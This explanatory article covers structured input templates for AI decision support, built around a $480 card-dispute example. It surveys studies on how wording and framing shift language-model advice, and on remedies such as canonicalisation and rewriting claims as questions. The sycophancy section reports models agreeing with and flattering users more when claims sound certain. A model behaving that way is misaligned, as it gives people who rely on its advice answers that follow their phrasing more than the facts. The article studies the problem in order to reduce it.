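# Structured input templates for AI decision support: limiting the effect of wording without opening new ways to game the system

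## What is a structured input template, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A structured input template is a fixed set of fields that someone must use to describe a case before an AI system gives advice on it. The system receives a short record, such as a type of case, an amount, a date and a few yes-or-no answers, instead of a customer's letter or a doctor's notes. These templates are used in decision support, where software recommends or scores an option but a person or an organisation remains responsible for the decision. Older decision-support software needed a form because it could process nothing else. A large language model, which reads and writes ordinary text, can accept a case in the user's own words, so the form is now optional. The main argument for using one is that the wording of a case can change the model's advice even when the facts are the same.

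Card disputes are a natural setting. A customer tells the bank that a charge is wrong, the merchant may contest this, and somebody has to decide who bears the loss. Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes on its network in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, and announced AI tools for handling them. One of these tools gives predictions to the staff who handle disputes, and the staff still make the decision.

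### One charge, two descriptions

Suppose a bank's AI system advises its staff on whether to refund a disputed $480 charge on a credit card. This is a constructed example, and so are the two descriptions of it. One customer writes:

> I am sick with worry. Somebody has stolen $480 from me in some shop! I absolutely did not make this charge. It happened twelve days ago, my card has been in my purse the whole time, and I have a boarding pass that proves I was in another city that day. I rang the shop and they flatly refused to help. You have to give me my money back.

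Another customer, in the same position, writes:

> I don't think a $480 charge from a shop, dated twelve days ago, is mine. As far as I know, I have had the card the whole time. I believe I was in another city that day, and there is a boarding pass. I phoned the shop, which declined to refund the charge. I would like a refund if possible.

The charge, the grounds, the document and the phone call are the same for both customers. If the system recommends a refund for the first customer but not the second, that is framing variation, a change in advice caused by a change in wording that leaves the relevant facts the same. The standard version in psychology uses numbers. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 60% chance of a good outcome and a 40% chance of not getting it. Both phrases describe the same gamble.

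"The same facts" is harder to define in ordinary prose. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used real complaints about US financial firms and sorted their features in advance. Priest classed vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness as delivery, which should not affect the remedy. The content that should affect it included the evidence cited, the severity of the harm and the bank's alleged error. Coherence and chronology fell in between, because a muddled complaint is harder to process but no less valid.

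Certainty is hard to classify as wording or content. "I don't think it is mine" may be a habit of speech, or it may be an honest report that the customer is unsure, which the bank ought to know. Priest treated certainty as content, instructing a model to preserve the strength and certainty of every claim when it rewrote complaints into one standard style. The $480 example assumes that both customers remember the day equally well and that the hedges are only a manner of speaking, but a bank can't assume this in real cases. Priest also used two AI models to check an earlier set of rewrites, all of them meant to keep every fact. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for changing a fact that could affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%.

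### An honest user and an interested one

Free text creates two problems, and it is easy to run them together because both show up as advice that follows the wording.

In one, an honest user words the case badly. The hedging customer above has a good claim but states it hesitantly. She does not know that her phrasing matters and would not know how to improve it. If she loses her refund because of it, she loses it for a reason unrelated to the charge.

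In the other, a user with a stake in the outcome is gaming the system, which means choosing what to enter, or how to word it, to get a particular recommendation rather than to describe the case accurately. This doesn't require lying, since a customer who has learned that outrage works can add it. But some disputes are false. Mekkaoui's *Chargebacks* describes first-party or "friendly" fraud, the card industry's term for when a real customer receives the goods and disputes the charge anyway. Merchants also have a stake in the outcome, and another of Visa's tools uses generative AI to draft their responses to disputes and scores their chance of winning.

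A template that solves one of these problems may not solve the other. Fixed fields help honest users by removing their phrasing from the record, but a user with a stake in the advice can still enter false information. An experiment that rewords complaints and counts how often the advice changes therefore tests protection against accidental differences in wording, but not what people do once they know the form and want the money.

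### The same case in six fields

Here is a first template for the $480 dispute, filled in.

| Field | Kind | Permitted values | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim type | category | charge not made by the customer; goods not delivered as agreed; wrong amount; other | charge not made by the customer |
| Amount | number | dollars | 480 |
| Days since the charge | number | whole days | 12 |
| Card in the customer's possession | yes/no | yes; no | yes |
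| Evidence held | category | none; document; police report | document |
| Earlier contact | category | none; merchant; bank; both | merchant |

Both descriptions produce these six entries if whoever fills in the template interprets them the same way. The system then receives identical input for the two customers. Its output may still vary from one run to the next, but not because one customer sounded more upset.

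The fields are close to the information that customers already provide under US law when they dispute a credit-card charge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes the rule as *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. The customer's written notice must reach the lender within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. It should give, as far as possible, the type, date and amount of the error and the customer's reasons for believing there is one. When a customer says the charge was unauthorised, the lender may request a signed statement or a copy of any police report, and may compare the charge with the customer's usual purchases.

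Even so, the template matches the rule only loosely. The legal time limit runs from when the lender sends the statement, so "days since the charge" only approximates the time that counts. A lender may not automatically deny a claim just because the customer has not filed a police report, so an entry of "none" under evidence cannot justify automatic refusal. The template also has no field for the customer's reasons, which the rule mentions alongside type, date and amount.

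### Kinds of field

HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, maintains *Questionnaire Item Type*, a list of the kinds of question an electronic questionnaire can contain. The list includes whole numbers, decimals, dates, yes/no answers, choices from a list, and short and long free text. Four of these kinds are enough for most purposes here.

A number field removes descriptive wording, so "only $480" and "a whole $480" both become 480. A yes/no field requires a definite answer even in cases that may not have one. For example, a customer who left her card behind a bar for an hour has to decide whether it was in her possession. Other categorical fields offer a longer list of fixed values. They work well when the designer has foreseen the cases, and badly when many cases end up under "other". A free-text field accepts any wording, including what the other fields keep out, so a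 template that includes one is only partly structured.

*How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani, 2025) groups on-screen fields by how much freedom they leave the user. Open fields are text boxes with few or no checks. Predetermined fields are menus and tick-boxes. Controlled fields, such as sliders and date pickers, accept any value within a set range. The study did not involve AI, but the grouping also applies to AI input templates, because the freedom that lets a user record an unusual fact also lets her phrase it persuasively.

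Whether an entry is true depends on where its value comes from, not on which of these kinds of field it is in. A field is verified if its value comes from, or is checked against, a source that the interested party does not control. The bank can read the charge's amount and date from its own ledger, but it has only the customer's word that the card never left her purse.

### Who fills it in

The person affected by the decision may fill in the template herself, as a customer does on a bank's website. She knows the case best and has the most to gain from the answer. She may also misread the categories, since the bank wrote them for its own purposes.

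A professional, such as a bank employee on the telephone or a nurse with a patient, may fill in the template on someone's behalf. Professionals usually have less at stake in any one case, but they have habits and little time. Drawing on interviews and observations, *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* describes physicians who were sometimes unsure how to complete structured fields and who, under time pressure, might click through them quickly to reach the next screen. A record can therefore look orderly and still be wrong, even if nobody tried to game it.

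An extractor, which is a model or a person that reads free text, may fill in the template instead. For example, Visa's document tool pulls key data from merchants' documents into a structured format for the analysts who review disputes, and can fill in response questionnaires on merchants' behalf. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* describes a language-processing system that helps clinicians record diagnoses in structured form. Such a system is appealing because all the clinicians whom the researchers watched in clinics preferred to write free text, but did so in such varied ways that colleagues had to gather information from several parts of a patient's record.

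With an extractor, the customer still writes her letter, but its wording now affects the extractor instead of the system that gives the advice. Suppose the extractor enters "other" under claim type for the letter that says "which I don't think is mine", but enters "charge not made by the customer" for the angry letter. The two records then differ because of framing, and this is harder to see because each record looks factual.

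### What an input template is not

An input template fixes the format in which a case is presented to a language model. Developers also use the word "template" for prompt templates and required output formats. A prompt template is the fixed text that the developer adds to every case, including the instructions, the policy, and perhaps some worked examples. A required output format determines how the model's answer is laid out.

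All of these can appear in a single call to a model. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, had models decide refund requests. In the prompt, they instructed the models to apply written criteria to the verified facts. The output format was a machine-readable record containing APPROVE or DENY and a one-sentence reason. They presented each case as a short fact sheet. One sheet described a computer game bought 9 days before the request and played for 3 hours, by a customer with no refunds in the past year. It also quoted the customer's complaint that an update had removed the online mode advertised on the store page. The complaint is free text inside an otherwise regular record, and it is the only ground for a refund because the playing time was over the policy's limit.

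The evidence suggests that fixing the prompt and the output format is not enough to standardise a system, because the wording of the input can still change its decisions. Zhang and colleagues made all seven of their models answer in the same fields, with a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain, and the recommendation still changed in 32.4% of comparisons between gain and loss wording. They built each scenario from a structured record, but the models read sentences written from that record, and those sentences introduced the differences in wording. Priest also kept the prompt and the answer options fixed for each system, and the same complaint written in two styles still led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs.

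### An old device with an old difficulty

Forms of this kind long predate language models. In the 1970s, doctors in Leeds began using a program that estimated the likely cause of acute abdominal pain from a standard form, by comparing the new patient with past ones. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of the program in eight British centres with 16,737 patients. In four of the centres, the trial divided the doctors into groups to separate the effect of the form from that of the computer. Doctors' first diagnoses were right 45.7% of the time in the baseline period, 56.7% with the form alone, and 64.8% with the form and computer together.

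So more than half of that gain came without any advice from the computer. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, harshly criticized research in this area for poor trial design and selective reporting, but also credited much of the benefit to structured data collection. The form probably helped because it listed what to find out, and a hurried junior doctor with a blank page will forget some of it. A customer writing to a bank may also forget relevant facts, so a template can add facts as well as remove phrasing. But the doctors had nothing to gain from one diagnosis over another, so the trial is evidence only about honest users, not about users with a stake in the decision.

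Medicine also has the longest experience with the main drawback of templates, which is reduced flexibility. Rosenbloom, Denny and colleagues (2011) described a tension between structure and flexible documentation in *Data from clinical notes*. The nurses interviewed for *Primary Care Nurses' Experiences of Structured Documentation* saw benefits in their template for patients with chronic lung disease, but they needed to go beyond it in conversation and sometimes add free text.

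A field limits the effect of wording by excluding everything its designer did not plan for, including relevant facts. Suppose the customer in the $480 case had lent her card to a nephew last month, and he had kept the number. Under the CFPB's rule, an unauthorised charge is one made by a person without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card, so lending him the card could decide the case. One sentence in a letter would cover this, but the template has no field for it. The customer still did not make the charge and still has the card, and all six entries would stay the same.

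Showing people the categories has its own drawback, because they learn from the list what counts. A customer whose new kettle works badly can see "goods not delivered as agreed" among the claim types but nothing about poor quality, because the rule excludes disputes over the quality of goods the customer has accepted. The rule does cover delivery of something different from what the customer ordered, so she may be tempted to say she ordered a different kettle. Hiding the list would remove that hint, but it would also hurt a customer whose parcel arrived late and who doesn't know that the bank needs the delivery date.

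## How much does wording change an AI system's advice?

Removing a customer's phrasing from the record helps only if the phrasing was affecting the advice. Estimates of that effect vary widely, from about 4 percentage points for questions about medical trials to more than 60 for a survival puzzle, for example. These two figures come from different measures, and in both cases the facts also differed slightly between the wordings.

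### Measuring the effect

In the basic test, testers reword a case without changing its facts and count how often the recommendation changes. Most language models generate text partly at random, so they can give different answers even to exactly the same input. Testers have to subtract the rate at which this happens, called the repeat baseline, before attributing any changes to the wording.

Suppose the bank writes up each of 200 past disputes in two ways, plainly and with hedges. It runs the plain versions twice, and the recommendation differs between the two runs in 16 disputes, or 8%. It then compares the plain versions with the hedged ones, and the recommendation differs in 30 disputes, or 15%. Without the repeat run, the bank would attribute all 30 differences to wording. A better estimate of the effect of wording is 15% minus 8%, or 7 percentage points.

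Baseline variation between repeated runs can be large even for recent models. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, two models each graded the same submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra's overall grade was the same in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5's was the same for 57.7%.

Subtracting the baseline, the rate at which repeated runs on the same wording disagree, understates the effect of wording when the system is noisy. Suppose the system recommends a refund with probability *p* for the plain version of a dispute and *q* for the hedged version. Two runs on the plain version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs on the hedged version with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One plain run and one hedged run disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two baselines from this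 leaves (*p* − *q*)². So if hedging cuts a customer's chance of a refund from 70% to 50%, the net disagreement is only 4 percentage points, although her chance fell by 20 points.

Comparing the share of refunds under each wording would show the full 20-point difference. But if a rewording wins refunds for ten customers and loses them for ten others, the share stays the same. It makes sense to report both the shares and the number of individual decisions that changed.

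The tester also has to decide what counts as a change. When Zhang and colleagues compared gain and loss wording, 98.1% of the changed recommendations moved into or out of "uncertain", so counting only outright reversals would have missed nearly all of them.

Someone also has to check that the rewrite kept the facts. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), one model rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models separately judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task. Of the 285 prompts, 262 passed. This filter is sensible but fallible, as the disagreement between Priest's two checking models showed.

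### A survival puzzle in two wordings

The largest effect comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which tested 82 models from 11 families on one puzzle. In the puzzle, everyone alive must choose A or B. People who choose A survive regardless, and people who choose B die if fewer than half choose B.

One wording of the choice describes the outcome for the individual: "If you choose option A, you will survive." The other describes the outcome for the group: if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. Each model answered each wording 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the individual wording and 68.8% of answers to the group wording.

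A gap of 64.5 points across 1,640 answers per wording is too large to be random variation, and it doesn't come from a few unusual models. The 18 GPT models went from 8.9% to 71.1%, the 14 Claude models from 0% to 71.4%, and the three Mistral models from 0% to 100%. Only the three DeepSeek models changed little, from 25% to 35%.

Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent, which is nearly right. The group wording leaves readers to infer that people who choose A survive when A wins, because it says only that those who choose B die. It also gives no rule for an exact tie. Some of the shift may therefore be a response to the missing assurance rather than to tone or emphasis. Real letters differ in the same way, since one customer states that her card never left her purse and another leaves the bank to infer it. Still, this is one puzzle with one pair of wordings, so it is weak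 evidence of how large the effect is in an ordinary dispute.

### Questions about medical trials

Wording has a much smaller effect when the questions are ones people might plausibly ask. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on medical questions, each accompanied by abstracts of the relevant clinical trials. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, smaller Qwen models and two specialised medical models. Each question had a positive form, such as whether a treatment works, and a negative form, such as whether it does not work, with the same abstracts attached to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified every answer by the conclusion the answer drew from the evidence.

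The researchers built 6,614 pairs of questions, each with a positive and a negative version, and ran the positive version twice to measure how often answers differ when the wording stays the same. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while answers to the positive and negative versions agreed 72.0% of the time. Changing the wording therefore raised disagreement from 23.8% to 28.0%, a net effect of 4.2 percentage points. Without the repeated run as a baseline, the full 28.0% would have looked like an effect of wording, almost seven times the net effect.

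The net effect was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points for four-turn conversations in which the user kept pressing the same view. Replacing technical terms with plain language made no detectable difference.

It is hard to say whether 4.2 points is too high or too low. Some pairs differ in their claims as well as their wording. In one version of a pair, the user's doctor says that the treatment will work, and in the other the doctor says that it won't. *FramingQA* (2026) separates the stance of a question from a premise it takes for granted, and these pairs change the premise, which would inflate the figure. But the models gave different answers on nearly a quarter of repeats, and with that much noise, the subtraction can make a substantial shift look small.

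### Doctors and models on the same messages

Unlike the other studies, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with professionals who do the job. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite clinical cases, including patients' posts on a Reddit medical forum. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient's own message sound more emphatic ("really", "very") or more uncertain ("I think", "maybe").

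Ten physicians and five models then answered three yes-or-no questions about the cases: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether to order a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original text counted as correct. Each model answered each question three times, and its majority answer counted, which reduces random variation.

A rewrite can accidentally change the clinical meaning, so for each question the researchers also compared results using only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and the rewrite. This removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the kind of rewrite. They then scored each model on the remaining cases before and after rewriting. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, but by 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2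 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

The physicians' score overstates how steady they were, because the filter kept only cases where their majority had held steady. The unfiltered results for gender give a fairer comparison. The physicians lost at most 2.4 points on any question. Llama, the steadiest model, was about as steady, with an average loss of 2.2 points, while DeepSeek, the least steady, lost an average of 15.0.

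Two cases show why patients couldn't protect themselves by learning to write better. A cancer patient reported difficulty and pain in swallowing for a week. The rewrite changed this to "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" to be a side effect. The physicians thought the patient should be seen and tested in both versions, but four of the five models, including GPT-4o, dropped both recommendations after the rewrite. In a forum post about stomach pain, hedging had the opposite effect, and all five models now recommended a test or referral, which the physicians thought unnecessary in either version.

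### When wording should count

"Some difficulty swallowing" sounds milder than "difficulty swallowing", and it is reasonable to expect a doctor to consider the difference. A system that ignored every difference in wording would lose information.

An AI system can legitimately respond to wording when the wording is evidence about something that matters to the decision and that the rest of the record doesn't already settle. For example, suppose four in five disputes like that of the customer who hedges about the $480 charge are valid, so the odds are 4 to 1 that her claim is valid. If customers with invalid claims hedge twice as often as customers with valid ones, her hedge halves the odds to 2 to 1, and the probability that her claim is valid falls from 80% to 67%. If both groups hedge equally often, her hedge carries no information, and a system is wrong to mark her down for it. These proportions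 are invented, but a bank could estimate real ones from disputes it has already resolved. The hedge should also matter less once the bank has seen the boarding pass.

Even if the correlation is real, acting on it may be a mistake. People writing in a second language may hedge more or less for reasons unrelated to the charge, and they would be penalized for it. A cue that is easy to fake also stops being informative once customers learn that it affects their refund.

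The right response also depends on the question. If a patient asks whether a treatment will work for her, her doctor's doubts are relevant, because the doctor may know something about her that the trials don't cover. Those doubts don't change what the trials found, which is what Yun and colleagues scored.

Researchers therefore need to decide which changes in wording should affect the advice before they count errors. Priest decided this in advance for each feature. Gourabathina and colleagues relied on the physicians' decisions, but acknowledged that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove two messages are clinically equivalent. For example, a patient whose symptoms sound slightly milder may still need the same appointment.

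### Does more information help?

Wording may only matter when the model has little other information. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* with choices between a safe option and a gamble. In one scenario, 600 people are at risk in a disease outbreak. The safe option saves 200 of them, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. A mirrored version describes the same safe option as 400 deaths.

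Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of cards from a set of seven, which covered subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
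| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The researchers had set 10 points as the limit for a gap that matters little, and the whole margin of error had to fall within it. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two passed. GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive to wording with four cards than with none.

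The improvement in the other models is also weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them any less sensitive to wording. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in deaths. Here again the facts may not be quite identical, since "200 people are saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400.

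Small changes in phrasing also mattered. Two paraphrases of each original scenario kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording, yet for one model the no-card gap varied by 50 points across the versions. A single figure for a model's sensitivity to framing is therefore of little use without the exact sentences used to measure it.

Another problem with the outbreak scenario is that it closely resembles a famous textbook experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect on the classic scenario until the prompt named the experiment. The effect then rose to 62 points, and to 79 points on newly invented scenarios. The model may have been reproducing patterns from its training data about how people behave in such experiments. Tests built on a bank's own disputes would avoid this problem.

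### Would a better model be enough?

All six models in the card study answered without first working through the problem. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which tested 20 models on choices between gambles, gives the best evidence that models which reason first behave differently. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly unaffected by the order of the options or by whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were sensitive to both. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference. If this carried over to real cases, a bank could limit the effect of wording by using a reasoning model, without restricting how customers write.

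But these gambles are a favourable test, because a model can score as consistent by doing arithmetic, and a disputed charge involves no such calculation. One pair offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The "loss" version turns the winnings into losses, which changes the facts as well as the wording. A model that multiplies amounts by probabilities takes the gamble in the first version, since an average win of 4,000 beats 3,500, and takes the certain loss in the second. The scoring rule treats these choices as perfectly consistent. A cautious person who prefers certainty both times would score as inconsistent, although the wording hadn't misled her.

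*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used management decisions instead and found no such advantage, even though it included two of the same models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment covered 30 scenarios and six biases, with 12,350 calls to seven models. Irrelevant changes to a scenario moved the reasoning models' answers further than those of their non-reasoning counterparts by about 3% of the answer scale, a difference that chance could explain. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the shifts. Framing moved the models' answers in the opposite direction from people's, so a correction based on human psychology would have made the answers worse.

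Kraishan's evidence is also limited. Only five scenarios tested framing, and GPT-5.1's reasoning was short, averaging fewer than 120 tokens (word fragments) per answer. But the triage results are consistent with Kraishan's. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which also reasons before it answers, lost more accuracy than any other model.

Results on stronger models from 2026 are mixed, and few of them involve pure rewording. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had models answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and most of this drop coincided with its searches finding the opposing evidence less often. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Suggesting a wrong answer adds a claim as well as changing the wording, but the result is still relevant because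 customers' letters contain many such claims.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), adding alarming phrases to crisis scenarios raised the rate at which GPT chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons from 12.8% to 17.0%, but had no significant effect on Claude or Gemini. In *SecJev* (2026), small models built to choose from fixed options gave the same answer to 95.4% to 98.4% of security questions after a paraphrase that left the evidence unchanged.

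Wording can change the probabilities a model reports even when its choice stays the same. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. On a classic framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in every answer under gain wording and in 97% of answers under loss wording, yet loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points. In a newly written version of the problem, its choice never changed, and loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points. Such shifts hardly matter if a bank's staff see only the choice, but they matter a great deal if the bank automatically refunds every claim above a certain probability.

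Better models can therefore reduce the problem, but a bank can't assume that a given strong model has solved it, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were about 40 points apart on the same test. The bank would have to run its own disputes through the model it plans to use, in several wordings and with repeats. If the net effect were a point or less and the probabilities were also stable, protecting honest customers from their own phrasing would be a weak reason to impose a template, though the template might still be useful as a checklist.

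## Does standardising the input make the advice more consistent?

If the wording of customers' letters affects the advice a bank's model gives, the bank could leave the letters unchanged and instruct the model to ignore how they are written. It could also use style standardisation, in which another model rewrites every letter in one style before the advising model reads it. Or it could use canonicalisation, which converts different descriptions of the same information into one standard form. A structured input template does this for a whole case.

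In experiments so far, fixed forms have worked better than instructions, and rewriting has had mixed results. But researchers have mostly tested fixed forms on a single piece of information, such as a probability, and rarely on a complete set of fields.

### One probability in a fixed form

The clearest comparison uses FrameBench-HPS, the benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues found that gain and loss wording led to different recommendations in 32.4% of comparisons. It has 240 scenarios, divided equally between health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. Each scenario has four versions, with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome, and each version has a neutral, a gain and a loss wording, which makes 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that the gain and loss wordings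 of every scenario described the same decision and facts.

Nearly all the changes involved "uncertain", and only 42 of the 6,644 comparisons (0.6%) went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording (1,301 cases), and another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Loss wording therefore tended to make the advice one step more negative. This would matter to a bank that pays out on "yes" and sends "uncertain" disputes for manual review. The rate of change ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%.

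The researchers then tried two remedies on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rewrote 32 scenarios they had set aside in a conversational style and ran every prompt three times. The first remedy was an instruction to identify the chances of success and failure before advising, and to rely on those numbers and the facts rather than on positive or negative phrasing. The second, canonicalisation, replaced the statement of the odds with one sentence giving both figures, such as 60% for a good outcome and 40% for no good outcome.

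| Condition | Recommendation changed | Yes/no reversal | Extra risk rating under loss wording (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 36.8% | 0.95% | 0.36 |
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Conversational, with the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalisation | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

Canonicalisation reduced disagreement to about the repeat baseline, which was 7.1% for the conversational prompts. The instruction removed only a third of the changes.

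Canonicalisation was bound to remove the framing effect in this experiment because it converts the gain sentence and the loss sentence to the same standard sentence. The model receives the same prompt in both cases, so only the repeat baseline remains, however sensitive the model is to framing. The experiment does show how much worse it is to leave the slanted wording in the prompt and ask the model to ignore it. It doesn't show how well canonicalisation would work on real letters, because the experiment started from exact percentages, and a customer may write only that something "usually works out", which gives no number to convert.

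Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the advice was correct. Most of their scenarios have no correct answer. Whether to invest in a friend's startup, for example, depends on how much the person minds losing the money. A model that answered "uncertain" to all 2,880 prompts would score a perfect 0% for changed recommendations, so consistency should be reported with a second measure. This could be fact sensitivity, which is how much the advice changes when a relevant fact changes. Advice about the startup should usually differ between a 20% and an 80% chance of success.

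### Turning a claim into a question

Rewriting the input can also work better than an instruction, at least when the rewrite removes what the model was reacting to. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Ask Don't Tell* examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of engaging critically.

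The study used 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. Each question had ten matching statements, such as a plain claim, the same claim introduced by "I believe that" or "I am convinced that", and negated versions of these. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, and two grader models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored close to zero. Answers to statements scored higher by 24 percentage points of the scale, and the more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answers were.

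The researchers then tried to get the same benefit for users who make statements. In the one-step method, the model restates the user's claim as a question and then answers it. In the two-step method, a separate model writes the question and passes it to the model that answers. They compared both methods with telling a model to repeat the claim and respond "without being sycophantic", and with a control condition in which the model only repeated the claim and responded.

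In the statistical model, a higher coefficient means more sycophancy. The coefficient was 1.13 for the control, 0.51 for the instruction, 0.16 for the one-step method and −0.55 for the two-step method. These are log odds, so the instruction multiplied the odds of an answer scoring above any given level by e^(0.51 − 1.13), or 0.54, a cut of 46% from the control. The same calculation gives cuts of 62% for the one-step method and 81% for the two-step method.

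The two-step method probably did best because the answering model received the question in place of the claim. In the one-step method, the claim is still in the input when the model answers. Another rewrite, which changed "I believe" to "the user believes", fits this explanation. It left the belief in the text and lowered the coefficient only from 1.42 to 1.19. The instruction lowered it to 0.73, so rewriting is not always better than an instruction.

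The rewrites were also less uniform than a fixed form would be. Turning claims into questions removed the "not" from the claim that shorter hospital stays do not improve recovery, but kept it in the claim that depression is not primarily caused by a chemical imbalance. Two people with opposite views about depression could therefore still send the model different questions.

Sycophancy is also only part of the problem. The graders scored agreement and flattery but did not assess whether people with opposite opinions got the same advice, and the team chose questions without a single correct answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises developers to use the system prompt to tell the model to rephrase the input as a question. This one-step method is easier to deploy but was less effective.

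A bank would also have to decide which information to keep when rewording a customer's claim. Changing "I absolutely did not make this charge" to "Did the customer make this charge?" would remove the insistence, but it would also leave out the customer's denial, the boarding pass and the dates, which the model still needs.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DEFRAME*, keep the user's wording and add the opposite wording. The model answers a question, restates it in the opposite frame, writes itself a guideline for answering both fairly, and revises its answer. They tested eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. The gap in bias between positively and negatively worded questions fell by 92% on average. On another benchmark, simpler instructions to be fair reduced harmful answers overall but often left the gap between the two wordings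 in place. The method needs four model calls per question. The BBQ improvement could simply reflect greater caution, because "Unknown" was the correct answer to every BBQ question they used.

### One standard style for every complaint

The fullest test of style standardisation is Priest's audit of consumer complaints. It also shows that "more consistent" can mean two different things. Priest took complaints from the CFPB's public database and had two models each rewrite them in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then decided whether the bank should do nothing, take a non-monetary step, or pay. The main results come from 1,000 complaints that Priest held back until the hypotheses were fixed.

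Writing that sounded older, more educated or higher in status got slightly more generous outcomes. On the 1,000 complaints, these group gaps (average differences in outcome between a writing style and its counterpart) were never more than half a percentage point in the share of payouts.

Individual instability, the chance that two versions of the same complaint get different decisions, was much larger, at 2.6% to 6.3% for decisions about money. The decision about money varied across the 36 versions for 14.6% of complaints with GPT-4o-mini and 22.9% with GPT-5-mini.

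A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a share *a* of complaints win money only when the writer sounds college-educated, and a share *b* only when the writer doesn't. The group gap is *a* − *b*, and the instability, meaning the share of complaints whose outcome depends on style, is *a* + *b*. If *a* is 2.4% and *b* is 2.0%, the gap is 0.4 percentage points and the instability is 4.4%. A remedy that makes both shares 2.2% closes the gap, but the outcome still depends on style for 4.4% of complaints.

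Priest took 500 of the complaints in all 36 styles, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each version in plain, neutral, polite English with events in chronological order, and had GPT-4o-mini and Jev decide again. On an outcome scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (payment), GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94%, from 0.031 to 0.002, and its status gap fell by 87%, from 0.024 to 0.003. The gaps had been associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness, which the rewrite changes.

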